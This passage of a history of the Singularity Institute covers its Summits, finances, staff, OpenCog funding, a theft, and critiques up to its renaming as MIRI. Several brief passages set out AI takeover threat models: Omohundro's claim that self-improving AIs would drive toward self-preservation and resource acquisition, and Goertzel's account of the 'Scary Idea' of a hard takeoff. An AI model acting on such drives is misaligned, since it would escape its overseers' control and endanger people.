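The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk that may have been most useful to the institute's case. He argued that a self-improving AI would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. It would seek more resources whatever its goals, so even without malice it could become a dangerous competitor to people. He proposed trying to teach AIs the highest human values. Yudkowsky warned that this was harder than it sounded, because an AI that enforced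 the values of the ancient Greeks would have vetoed a society that banned slavery and gave women rights.

Bailey ended his report by urging readers to support the institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* described the speakers and audience as serious and the mood as "academic". The 2007 Summit had fewer seats than the one at Stanford, but the institute seems to have made its own case much better.

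It also lost money on the event, before counting any gifts that followed. Reinhart took the cost of $101,577 from several sections of the institute's tax return. For 600 people, that is about $169 each, more than three times the ticket price. The commenter who priced the Stanford event thought the 2007 one must have cost more than $110,000 and ticket sales had brought in $50,000. The ticket figure looks high, because it would mean 1,000 tickets at $50. Six or seven hundred tickets would have raised $30,000 to $35,000, so donors and sponsors probably paid for about two-thirds of the Summit.

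### San Jose, October 2008

The institute moved the third Summit to a smaller theatre and cut it to one day. It took place on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose and sold out with 500 people, according to The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008*. Fox (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, passed on a press release listing 21 speakers, including Vinge, Marvin Minsky, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, and science journalist John Horgan.

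Yudkowsky announced that registration cost "actual money this year", and expected complaints. He explained that the earlier Summits had been successful with the media but not "fundraising successes", so Emerson was trying something different. Donors, including Thiel, would add two dollars for every dollar paid in registration fees, as a kind of challenge grant.

The announcement misled Reinhart, who cited Yudkowsky's post when he wrote that the Summit was free until 2008. But the institute had sold $50 tickets in 2007, and Reinhart himself noted that it first received income from the Summit that year. In 2008, the institute stopped pricing tickets mainly to fill a large hall. It went much further in 2009, when a weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The low price in 2007 had probably been unnecessary, at least for an audience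 of entrepreneurs and investors.

Such an audience did not always learn what the institute hoped to teach. One visitor wrote in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that the day had convinced him leaving the Singularity out of a long-term business plan would increasingly look like "a sign of incompetence". He expected the arguments for it to persuade more and more people. This was good publicity for the idea, but he treated the Singularity as a trend for companies to plan for, while the institute needed people to see it as a danger that somebody had to prevent.

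### Who founded the Summit?

Credit for the Summit changed as it became better known. In 2006 Emerson insisted that Stanford was the organiser. By August 2007 he was telling the press that the need for wider discussion was "why I have created the summit". The 2008 press release named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and did not mention Stanford.

Emerson left the institute in early 2009. MIRI's later page *Singularity Summit* names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders, listing the institute in place of its former director.

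Anissimov may also deserve some credit for the idea of the summit. According to a biography at World Transformed, he "co-created the concept" in 2005, when he was 21. The date is plausible, because the institute was already raising money for the Stanford conference that winter. But the biography is promotional and does not name the other creator.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because thinking of the Summit, paying for it and organising it were different jobs. Anissimov may well have helped think of it. Emerson almost certainly did the most to make it happen, since he had already helped run a conference at Stanford and was the press contact for all three Summits. Thiel supplied money and moderated, and Kurzweil was the main attraction in 2006. Kurzweil had also become one of the institute's directors before the 2008 press release, as Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative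 Competition* (2007) reported. That gave the institute another reason to call him a founder.

The Symbolic Systems Program has the most reason to complain. It gave the first Summit a hall and the use of Stanford's name when the institute had little reputation, and within two years the institute had stopped mentioning the program in its accounts of the event.

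## Staff, research and finances in 2007 and 2008

By January 2008 the institute had a team of nine and more than half a million dollars. These details come from "Master Document", an internal planning paper dated 9 January 2008, which somebody posted online later, when the institute had changed so much that sharing it seemed harmless. "Master Document" was a rough draft, labelled version 0.1, with only the word "Text" under "Mission", "Goals" and "Guiding Principles". Several projects have placeholder names, such as the "[X] Summit" or the "[X] Challenge", so the staff may have been planning a new brand. But the paper does give names and sums, and other sources support some of them.

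### Nine posts and three salaries

The table sets the nine posts in the draft beside the salaries on the institute's tax return for 2008.

| Team member | Post in January 2008 | Salary for 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow | $88,610 |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research | None |
| David Hart | Director of open source projects | None listed |
| Tyler Emerson | Executive director | About $60,000 |
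| Susan Fonseca-Klein | Chief administrative officer | About $37,000 |
| Bruce Klein | Director of outreach | None listed |
| Jonas Lamis | Director of partnerships | None listed |
| Pejman Makhfi | Director of venture development | None listed |
| Colby Thomson | Director of strategy | None listed |

The first three posts concerned research, and the other six dealt with management, publicity, partners, planning and paperwork. Seven of the nine people had "director" in their titles, but only Emerson sat on the board.

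The institute spent about $200,000 on staff in 2008. The three salaries account for about $185,600 of that, and the employer's payroll taxes on them would have been roughly $14,000, which leaves almost nothing for anyone else. The other six were therefore volunteers, or contractors whose fees the institute reported elsewhere. The blanks in the last column would not prove this on their own, because a charity's return need not name every employee. Goertzel at least had other work. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from his time at the institute, describes him as acting chief executive of a software company called Novamente and as overseer of a second firm, Biomind.

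Anissimov is missing from the draft, although the institute had hired him full-time in August 2005. He had probably left by January 2008. If so, he rejoined the institute when it appointed him media director in early 2009.

In 2008 Yudkowsky earned nearly 50% more than Emerson, who ran the institute, and 3.7 times his old fellowship of $24,000. Brandon Reinhart, in *SIAI*, found that Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% that year, which implies a salary of about $74,000 in 2007. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned more as a software developer. Total officers' pay had fallen steadily since jumping in 2006, so the institute must have been spending less on its other officers.

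The 2009 return lists about $95,000 in pay for Yudkowsky, who said the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary early. His explanation is consistent with the 2008 rate, at which thirteen months' pay comes to just under $96,000.

### A director who did not know it

The draft lists five directors: Brian and Sabine Atkins, Emerson, Ray Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi. The Atkinses were still on the board more than five years after they stopped paying for the institute's research. Yudkowsky, who had been a director in 2002, is not on the list.

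He may really have left the board. A hasty draft could omit a director by mistake, but it is unlikely to omit the institute's best-known member, especially when the same document lists him as research fellow. The tax returns list him as an officer, but officers need not be directors. In 2011, a commenter on Reinhart's review again listed him as a director, along with Michael Vassar, by then the institute's president, and three large donors.

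He may have left the board because of the conflict of interest he had described in 2002, when he had a vote on the money that paid him. Without a seat, he would have had no vote on his 20% pay rise. But Emerson also drew a salary and kept his seat, so the institute was not barring paid staff from the board.

Someone who later reviewed the board's minutes concluded that Kurzweil and Emerson had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil did not know he was a director for most of his time on the board. Directors have a legal duty to oversee a charity's affairs, which he could hardly do without knowing he was one. In practice the board had at most four active members, including the founding couple. The draft's policy standards included an instruction to staff to "Truthfully represent our work and corporate structure, privately and publicly."

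The eight advisers were a stronger group than the first four. Bostrom, de Grey, Peterson and Thiel remained. The newcomers were Peter Cheeseman of NASA's Ames Research Center, Neil Jacobstein of Teknowledge, Barney Pell of Powerset and Stephen Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit. All four worked in AI, which none of the original advisers did, and were based in the Bay Area. The institute had moved there partly to find collaborators, and it seems to have found some.

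### The balance and the budget

The draft gives a balance of $568,842, 17.5 times the $32,450 the institute had at the end of 2004. Nearly all the growth came in the last two years.

| Date | Balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | $32,450 | |
| Start of 2006 | $95,105 | + $62,655 |
| 9 January 2008 | $568,842 | + $473,737 |

The institute took in about $474,000 more than it spent in 2006 and 2007, if the draft used the same accounting method as the tax returns. Since the 2007 Summit cost $101,577, its income for the two years was therefore at least $575,000. It must have been a good deal higher, because the institute also had to pay salaries.

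The table uses the opening balance that the institute reported for 2006, which is $70,179 lower than the one implied by its 2005 return. Reinhart attributed the difference to missing programme costs. The lower balance is probably right, because the 2005 return lists an estimated $72,000 for those costs.

The budget in the draft divided the institute's spending like this:

| Purpose | Budget | Share |
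|---|---|---|
| Research | $188,000 | 48% |
| Administration | $78,000 | 20% |
| Outreach | $75,000 | 19% |
| Operations | $49,800 | 13% |
| Total | $390,800 | 100% |

The draft rounds the total to $391,000. At that rate of spending, the balance would have lasted more than 17 months with no new income. In November 2002, the institute had enough to pay Yudkowsky for four months.

The budget was probably too low. The institute budgeted only about three-quarters of the 2007 Summit's cost for all outreach, so it must have expected sponsors and ticket buyers to pay for the next Summit directly. Emerson and Fonseca-Klein together earned about $97,000, well over the amount budgeted for administration, although the institute may have charged part of their time to other budget categories.

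### Three donors

Three people gave the institute a total of $323,000 in 2007. Thiel, its best-known patron, gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

Their gifts would have covered 83% of the January budget. Without them, and with all else equal, the institute would have started 2008 with about $246,000, enough for seven and a half months. It had far more money than in 2002 but was still at risk if any one of the three donors had a bad year, as the Atkinses had.

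The institute seems to have seen the problem. Its draft described it as supported "almost solely" by individuals, and it hoped to add foundations, companies and paying members. Members would give between $20 and $1,000 a year, on the model of groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. This reversed Yudkowsky's original plan, in which he saw no point in paid memberships. The institute hoped to build a main fund or endowment, and it kept the yearly matching grant that had worked with Thiel.

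The institute ran a deficit in 2008, its only one between 2002 and 2009. Reinhart took this to be the spending of surplus money from 2007, which is reasonable, since donors do not usually give to a small charity so that it can hold 17 months of reserves. But he judged that the institute did more in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less. The institute reported 2008 on the short form, the 990-EZ, after three years of full returns, so it published less detail about the deficit than about the earlier surpluses.

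### OpenCog

In 2008 the institute spent part of its new money on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. The institute and Novamente, Goertzel's company, provided the project's first funding, and Novamente also contributed code and designs it had developed between 2001 and 2007.

OpenCog had two basic parts. The AtomSpace stored knowledge in the computer's memory, in a form that different kinds of AI program could share, and the CogServer scheduled and ran those programs. Researchers could plug in their own methods for learning, reasoning or understanding language, and a design called OpenCog Prime described how the pieces might be combined to produce AGI. *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's website, gives the long-term goal as speeding up the development of beneficial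 AGI, including "tools and protocols for AGI safety".

In January 2008 the institute began paying for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Yudkowsky had been asking for programmers since 2003, and these may well have been the first the institute paid, though they were working on Goertzel's design rather than Yudkowsky's. The size of the grant is uncertain, but the budget suggests it was no more than about $99,000, which was the research money left for OpenCog and everything else after Yudkowsky was paid.

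Eleven students also worked on the project that summer, paid by Google through its Summer of Code, which supports students who write open-source software. Some accounts call them interns, but they were not part of the summer intern programme that the institute started that year.

Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a report by someone in the project, picks out four of the students:

- Filip Maric rewrote the core of a program that works out the grammar of English sentences. His version found the best reading of a sentence faster than the old one.
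- Cesar Maracondes, whom Pitt supervised, moved much of a system for reasoning about probabilities from Novamente's private code into OpenCog.
- Bhavesh Sanghvi built a graphical interface for OpenBiomind, a related set of tools for analysing biological data.
- Paul Cao added a new machine-learning method to the same tools.

This was useful work, but none of it was about safety, and half of it was for biologists. The most successful projects were those that someone could divide into "summer sized chunks". Reason had recommended dividing the work similarly in 2001, when he urged the institute to try open source.

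OpenCog resolved only one of Yudkowsky's three objections from that exchange. Volunteers could start from Novamente's code, but nobody yet understood general intelligence well enough to copy it, and the students were scattered around the world, not a close-knit team.

### Why the institute hired Goertzel

Goertzel became director of research in 2007. He had a doctorate, more than 70 publications and experience of running Webmind, an AI company with over 120 employees that failed when the internet bubble burst. Yudkowsky had none of these things. He later suggested that the institute had funded OpenCog to satisfy critics who would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and had appointed Goertzel to satisfy others who objected to Yudkowsky's lack of credentials. He complained that neither step changed anybody's mind, and that only association with famous people, such as Thiel as a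 donor and Kurzweil on the board, had made the institute more credible.

Goertzel's role was narrower than his title implied. According to the Lifeboat Foundation biography, he was responsible for the direction of the institute's research division. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a post on his blog, he wrote that he never directed any research there except OpenCog. Other people directed the rest, and occasional discussions of closer collaboration had no result. He did not resent this, and thought it normal in a small, young organisation.

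Goertzel also had a conflict of interest, because the charity whose research he nominally directed was paying people to develop software that came from his own company, Novamente. The arrangement may have been fair, since Novamente gave its code away and supplied staff, and Goertzel took no salary from the institute. But Yudkowsky had once thought it necessary to restrict which donations could fund his own pay, and the institute does not seem to have announced a similar rule for OpenCog.

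Yudkowsky worked separately, writing essays on rationality for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. At the end of 2008 he and Hanson debated there how suddenly a self-improving AI might outstrip the rest of the world. Two chapters Yudkowsky had written earlier, on biases in judging risk and on AI, came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. His progress on the theory of Friendly AI was harder to see. Reinhart advised the institute to tell donors from time to time what Yudkowsky and the other research fellows were doing, and a commenter on the review described Yudkowsky's AI work as a separate "box" from everything else.

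### Software first or safety first

The institute was now paying for research that its founder thought could end in disaster. In January 2005, Yudkowsky had written that if Novamente ever reached its goal, "we all die", and that he would otherwise already have been working for Goertzel. The policy Emerson announced in 2004 required proof of a good outcome before any such project began, and nobody had that proof in 2008.

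Goertzel's post gives the fullest account of the disagreement, though from one side and two years later. He wrote it after readers influenced by the institute had told him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. He called their view the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first having a provably safe design will very probably wipe out the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from what he had read and heard:

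1. Of all the minds that could exist, very few would be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with values only roughly like ours might soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. This is known as a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design, it would probably emerge from a hard takeoff with no respect for people's right to exist.

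Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other beings. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had plainly become as intelligent as a very bright person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm opinion on the fourth, and thought people could form one only by experimenting with early AGIs.

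He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to the real world only through assumptions about physics, which scientists keep revising. It would also need an exact definition of friendliness, and people mostly understand their own values intuitively. He suspected that any AGI able to run on a realistic computer would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that was closer to being provably safe, but it would have needed far too much computing power.

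He proposed instead to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers or household robots, and study how they behaved. Researchers would develop a theory of AI ethics from the results, and humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought delay was also harmful, because people were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

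The two sides differed most over whether researchers would get a warning before AGI became dangerous. If AGIs improve gradually, researchers can learn from the weak ones and stop in time, and a theory written without experiments is likely to be wrong. If a weak AGI can become a very strong one before anyone reacts, known as a hard takeoff, the experiment that reveals the danger may be the last. Goertzel's case depended on gradual improvement, but he admitted that he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with much confidence. This weakens his plan more than he acknowledged, because even a modest chance of losing everything is a good reason to do some of the theory first.

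In 2008 OpenCog was a knowledge store, a scheduler and a collection of unfinished parts, so the institute was unlikely to cause the disaster it feared. The stronger objection is that it was spending scarce money on work that companies and universities were already willing to do, while almost nobody else was paying for safety theory. Supporters later asked how the institute could persuade other people not to build an AGI when its own director of research was trying to build one.

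Yudkowsky eventually explained that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When someone asked whether he meant that Goertzel was careful or that Goertzel would fail, Yudkowsky said he meant only that Goertzel would fail, which implied that the grant was safe only because it would not achieve its purpose.

Emerson had been the grant's main supporter, and the institute's interest in OpenCog faded after Vassar took over from him in early 2009. Goertzel gave up his title in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser. He wrote that the early money had been "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground".

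### A new purpose on the tax return

The institute also changed its stated purpose on its return for 2007. It replaced "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" with two aims, which Timelines quotes in full. The first was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", which restated the old purpose in more technical words. The second was a new aim, to support research and help create a community of researchers working on AGI and on "Safe and Friendly" AI.

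OpenCog fitted the second aim well, since it was an AGI project run largely by people outside the institute. Whoever wrote the new wording may have had OpenCog in mind, because a charity normally files its return in the following year, and by then the institute had probably agreed to fund the project. The wording also treated AGI and safe AI as two subjects, and a researcher could join the community by working on either.

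In May 2007, KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) gave the public a milder description of the institute, as a research and educational body that wanted to make AI more likely to benefit everyone. The description did not mention that the institute meant to build an AI itself.

The institute kept the new purpose on its returns for 2008 and 2009. In 2010, the year Goertzel stepped down, it changed the wording again so that the community it hoped to create would focus only on "safe Artificial General Intelligence."

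## How the early choices shaped outreach after 2008

Emerson left the institute in early 2009, and Michael Vassar took over as president. Vassar introduced himself to supporters on 16 February in a post, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), and asked them to contact him instead of Emerson. He did not say why Emerson had left. Anissimov became media director at about the same time.

Vassar had a business degree and had been chief strategist of an online music licensing firm. He already belonged to the institute's circle through SL4 and Foresight's conferences, and wrote that he had played a major role in arranging the matching funds for the institute's 2007 challenge grant. He lived in Manhattan and spent part of his time in Silicon Valley, so the institute, which had moved to be near its donors, now had a president who was near them for only part of the year.

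He inherited two ways of reaching people, the Summit and Yudkowsky's essays. He promised to build on the Summit, but also wanted the institute to publish more research and tell supporters more about it.

### What the Summit brought in

The Summit moved to New York in October 2009. Over lunch on the first day, two hedge fund managers told Forbes they had flown in from London for the weekend because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Like the visitor in 2008 who wanted the Singularity in every business plan, they had come to learn about a trend rather than to prevent a disaster.

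The Summit at least no longer lost the institute money. Brandon Reinhart found in *SIAI* that the 2010 event in San Francisco brought in more than it cost. He also credited the Summits with articles in Popular Science, the Guardian and TIME, and hundreds of thousands of online viewers.

A few of the people who came to the Summit helped the institute more than the publicity did. Tomer Kagan became a donor and joined the board, and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote two papers on the Singularity. In a conversation released by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who became a major donor, said he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas.

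The Summit could also attract sceptics. Holden Karnofsky, a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in a 2010 post for the organisation that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. But he planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to go.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. When he interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them that many impressive people had loose connections with the institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission.

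### Essays as a recruiting channel

Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in February 2009, using his posts from Overcoming Bias as its first material. In 2003 he had hoped that a book on rationality would attract programmers. The posts, known as the Sequences, did much to attract them without a publisher.

He explained the strategy in a 2011 interview. After several years of failing to get others involved, he had realised he needed to go back and teach the basics. He thought AI research could not compete for donations with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless people knew about errors such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many. Since he began explaining these things, he said, the institute had been "growing at a better clip" and attracting more interesting people.

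Yudkowsky was judging his own work, and he started writing for Overcoming Bias within a year of Thiel's first gift and the first Summit, either of which could have caused the growth. Where recruits came from is better evidence. Timelines quotes a list of 2009 accomplishments in which the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of that year's visiting fellows first discovered the institute there.

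LessWrong worked as a recruiting channel partly because it was not about the institute. The site banned discussion of AI in its first months, through April, so newcomers could spend weeks reading about probability and bias before anyone asked them to worry about superintelligence. By then they had absorbed much of the reasoning behind that concern, as people who stayed on SL4 had.

In February 2010 Yudkowsky also began publishing a novel online in instalments, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero applies scientific thinking to magic. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, had not expected much from it, but in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he guessed that it brought in a fifth to a quarter of the money from the summer 2011 matching campaign.

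The essays cost the institute little, since it was already paying Yudkowsky, but they took years of his time. In February 2011 he was turning the Sequences into two books, and he planned to return to AI full-time only after the institute had set up a separate organisation for rationality training. Donations meant to support his theory of Friendly AI mostly funded other work.

### The Visiting Fellows

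The Visiting Fellows programme tested whether LessWrong readers would come to work for the institute. It began with a notice on the site in spring 2009, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*. LessWrong had a ban on discussing AI at the time, but made an exception for the notice because summer was close. Applicants were to write to Anna Salamon, who did the first screening. The only firm requirements were to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk.

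In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers lived and worked in a large house in Santa Clara. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon 2009) invited more people to come at any time of year. The projects included papers on AI risk, popular articles and videos, and a website called The Uncertain Future, which let visitors enter their own forecasts about technology and see what followed from them.

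One of the first fellows, a Swedish software developer, wrote in the comments that he gave up five weeks of holiday from his job to work on the Summit's website, The Uncertain Future and several papers. He later returned to the house and found a programming job in the Bay Area so he could donate part of his pay and help with more projects. His biggest regret was having read the site for so long before getting in touch.

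Several other commenters said that the institute's job description for seed AI programmers, from about 2002, had put them off or made them think the institute could use only geniuses and donors. Salamon instead told people who doubted themselves to apply: "Let us be the one to say 'no'". Yudkowsky admitted that she and Vassar's other recruits could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

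By summer 2010, visitors could stay from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010). Reinhart lists five papers that the institute's visiting and permanent fellows produced in 2009, four of them for conferences on computing and philosophy. This was a clear improvement on earlier years, when Yudkowsky had written almost everything.

In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that the programme cost about $15,000 a month. That is $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's total spending of roughly $500,000. They also said it had "almost paid for itself" in donations, but Jasen Murray, who ran the programme and was the main interviewee, did not explain which gifts he was counting.

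Insiders later disagreed about what the programme had been for. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one recalled that its main purpose was to develop people for useful roles, including as replacements for the existing managers. Another doubted this. He said the institute had scored fellows with a points system that rewarded conference papers and "karma", the votes that LessWrong users give one another's posts. Fellows could earn points for cleaning the house or driving people around, but not for improving the organisation. When he offered to help run the institute, somebody told him he was "too competent" and should start another business instead.

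But the programme did bring the institute a manager, Muehlhauser. He had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply, even as an unpaid fellow, until Louie Helm, a volunteer, talked him into it over Skype. He arrived in April 2011, joined the staff as a researcher in September and was running the institute by November. Vassar gave up his salary to start a medical company but kept the title of president until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*.

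The institute had planned to get papers, but it found an executive director. It could easily have overlooked him because its points system did not measure what he turned out to be good at.

### The theft

In November 2009 the institute discovered that someone had been stealing from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, about 22% of its $541,080 budget. According to Timelines, Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who had started that September, uncovered the theft. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December, and she later became chief operating officer.

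In its tax filing, the institute blamed a contractor for the theft, but Muehlhauser later wrote of two former employees. For years the institute said little else about it in public. In a comment on Reinhart's 2011 review, one reader called the theft "totally embarrassing" for an organisation that wanted to protect humanity from disaster, and worried that the institute was hiding information out of embarrassment.

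Someone who knew the institute's affairs replied that board members could now check its bank accounts online at any time and reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. The institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, to deter anyone else from doing the same. It must have gone to civil court as well, because Muehlhauser reported in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012) that it had won stipulated judgments, court orders agreed to by both sides, requiring the two people to repay everything. It had recovered several thousand dollars by then. The institute had also merged its accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members checked them, as did a treasurer who was on neither the staff nor the board.

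These are ordinary precautions, and the institute could have taken them years earlier at almost no cost. In 2000 the three founders were left to check one another's work, but there was little money to lose. By 2009 the institute was handling more than half a million dollars a year, and its controls had not kept up with that growth.

By 2011 the board had changed too. It consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, so most of the directors were funders, as in 2000. Recent donors have good reason to check a charity's finances, so this board was probably better at preventing theft. It was no better placed to question the mission, since the donors had given because they believed in it.

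### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Much of his long post disputed its theory of AI, but he also asked whether it was the kind of organisation that donors should bet on. He made several complaints about its record:

- It lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at Summits, Karnofsky thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil trusted in openness and strong institutions to keep AI safe.
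- It avoided tests of its own ability. It could have tried to produce something that outsiders would recognise as an achievement, such as a commercial product.
- Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, without good evidence. He thought this made them too quick to dismiss critics and too inclined to hire people who already agreed with them.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training.
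- It had allowed a very large theft for its size, and had not explained it properly.

He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. People who cared about existential risk could put their gifts in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better organisation.

Karnofsky had already raised the complaint about tests in the February 2011 interview, when he asked for patents, publications or products. The staff answered that useful discoveries about AI might be dangerous to publish, and that the institute had often changed direction. Their example was Flare, an unfinished programming language from 2001, which they said "could have taken off" if Yudkowsky had not decided that it was the wrong problem. Flare was weak evidence of ability, and citing it ten years later lent some support to Karnofsky's point.

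Muehlhauser saw a draft of the critique and agreed with much of its criticism of the institute's past competence, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favour. In his reply that July, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation, and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought commercial products would have been a distraction.

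He defended the time spent on outreach, writing that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of interested people large enough to include a few exceptional mathematicians. The institute had lacked both until very recently, he argued, so it first had to build a movement through LessWrong, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit. This is a fair answer, given that the whole institute was spending about $500,000 a year. But it does not explain why one or two people could not have published more theory in the meantime, since Yudkowsky had worked on the subject with far less money in 2001.

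A shortage of money did not explain the poor management either. Muehlhauser pointed out in the comments that a donor database, a strategic plan and proper tracking of expenses were all "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". The institute had been recruiting well-known advisers since 2004, but had apparently used most of them only for their names. When Muehlhauser called the advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked them for advice.

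Yudkowsky explained that he could not run the organisation and knew it. He had hoped that others would manage it while he wrote or worked on theory, but they had not succeeded either. The institute survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors gave it enough money to take risks on new people. A commenter with experience of Wikipedia's charities thought this was normal, and that small groups of enthusiasts often take years to become professional organisations. He may well have been right, but the institute was asking for money on the grounds that its people reasoned better than most.

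### Selling the Summit

Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. The institute agreed to help produce some later Summits and to change its name to avoid confusion. It put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The newsletter does not give the price.

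In the newsletter, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had concentrated on building a movement for 12 years and that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." It now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. A new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, had already taken over rationality training. Eight people helped pay for the change by putting up $115,000 in matching funds that winter, among them two earlier supporters, Edwin Evans, who had sent $7,000 in 2004, and Robert Zahra, one of the three big donors of 2007.

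The institute became MIRI in January 2013. In April, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for cutting back on outreach. It was not clear that more publicity would achieve much, and centres at Oxford and Cambridge were starting to do the same work with prestige MIRI could not match. The Oxford centre was the Future of Humanity Institute, directed by Nick Bostrom, one of MIRI's first two advisers. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the policy and left most outreach to the Oxford and Cambridge centres, a new institute at MIT, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

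MIRI used the time it saved for mathematics. Yudkowsky and three others met for a week in November 2012 for its first research workshop. MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, so it could have held 20 for the price of the 2007 Summit. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that the institute published about as much research on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined. The increase was a good result for the new policy, but it also showed how little the institute had published on its main subject in its first 12 years, as Karnofsky had complained.

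Singularity University dropped the Summit's original tradition, according to Timelines, and EA Global, a conference for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, took on some of its character. Labenz, who had produced the last three Summits, organised EA Global in some years.

### Investors and company founders

Some of the people who met through the institute went on to try to build AGI, the technology it feared. In his first post as president, Vassar had praised the work of Shane Legg, a researcher who had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch. In 2010 Legg cofounded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI. He and his cofounder Demis Hassabis met Thiel through that year's Summit, and Thiel became one of their first investors. By July 2012 Hassabis had raised several million dollars in venture capital. Yudkowsky noted this in a passage on serious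 AGI projects, which Muehlhauser quoted in his reply to Karnofsky.

Tallinn's 2011 correspondence with Karnofsky about the institute began with a telephone call. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, according to Timelines. Ten years later, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because he was needling Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. Legg and Hassabis already meant to build AGI when they met Thiel, and might have found another backer in time. But in 2010 very few rich investors took the idea seriously, and the institute had spent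 five years cultivating Thiel, who did.
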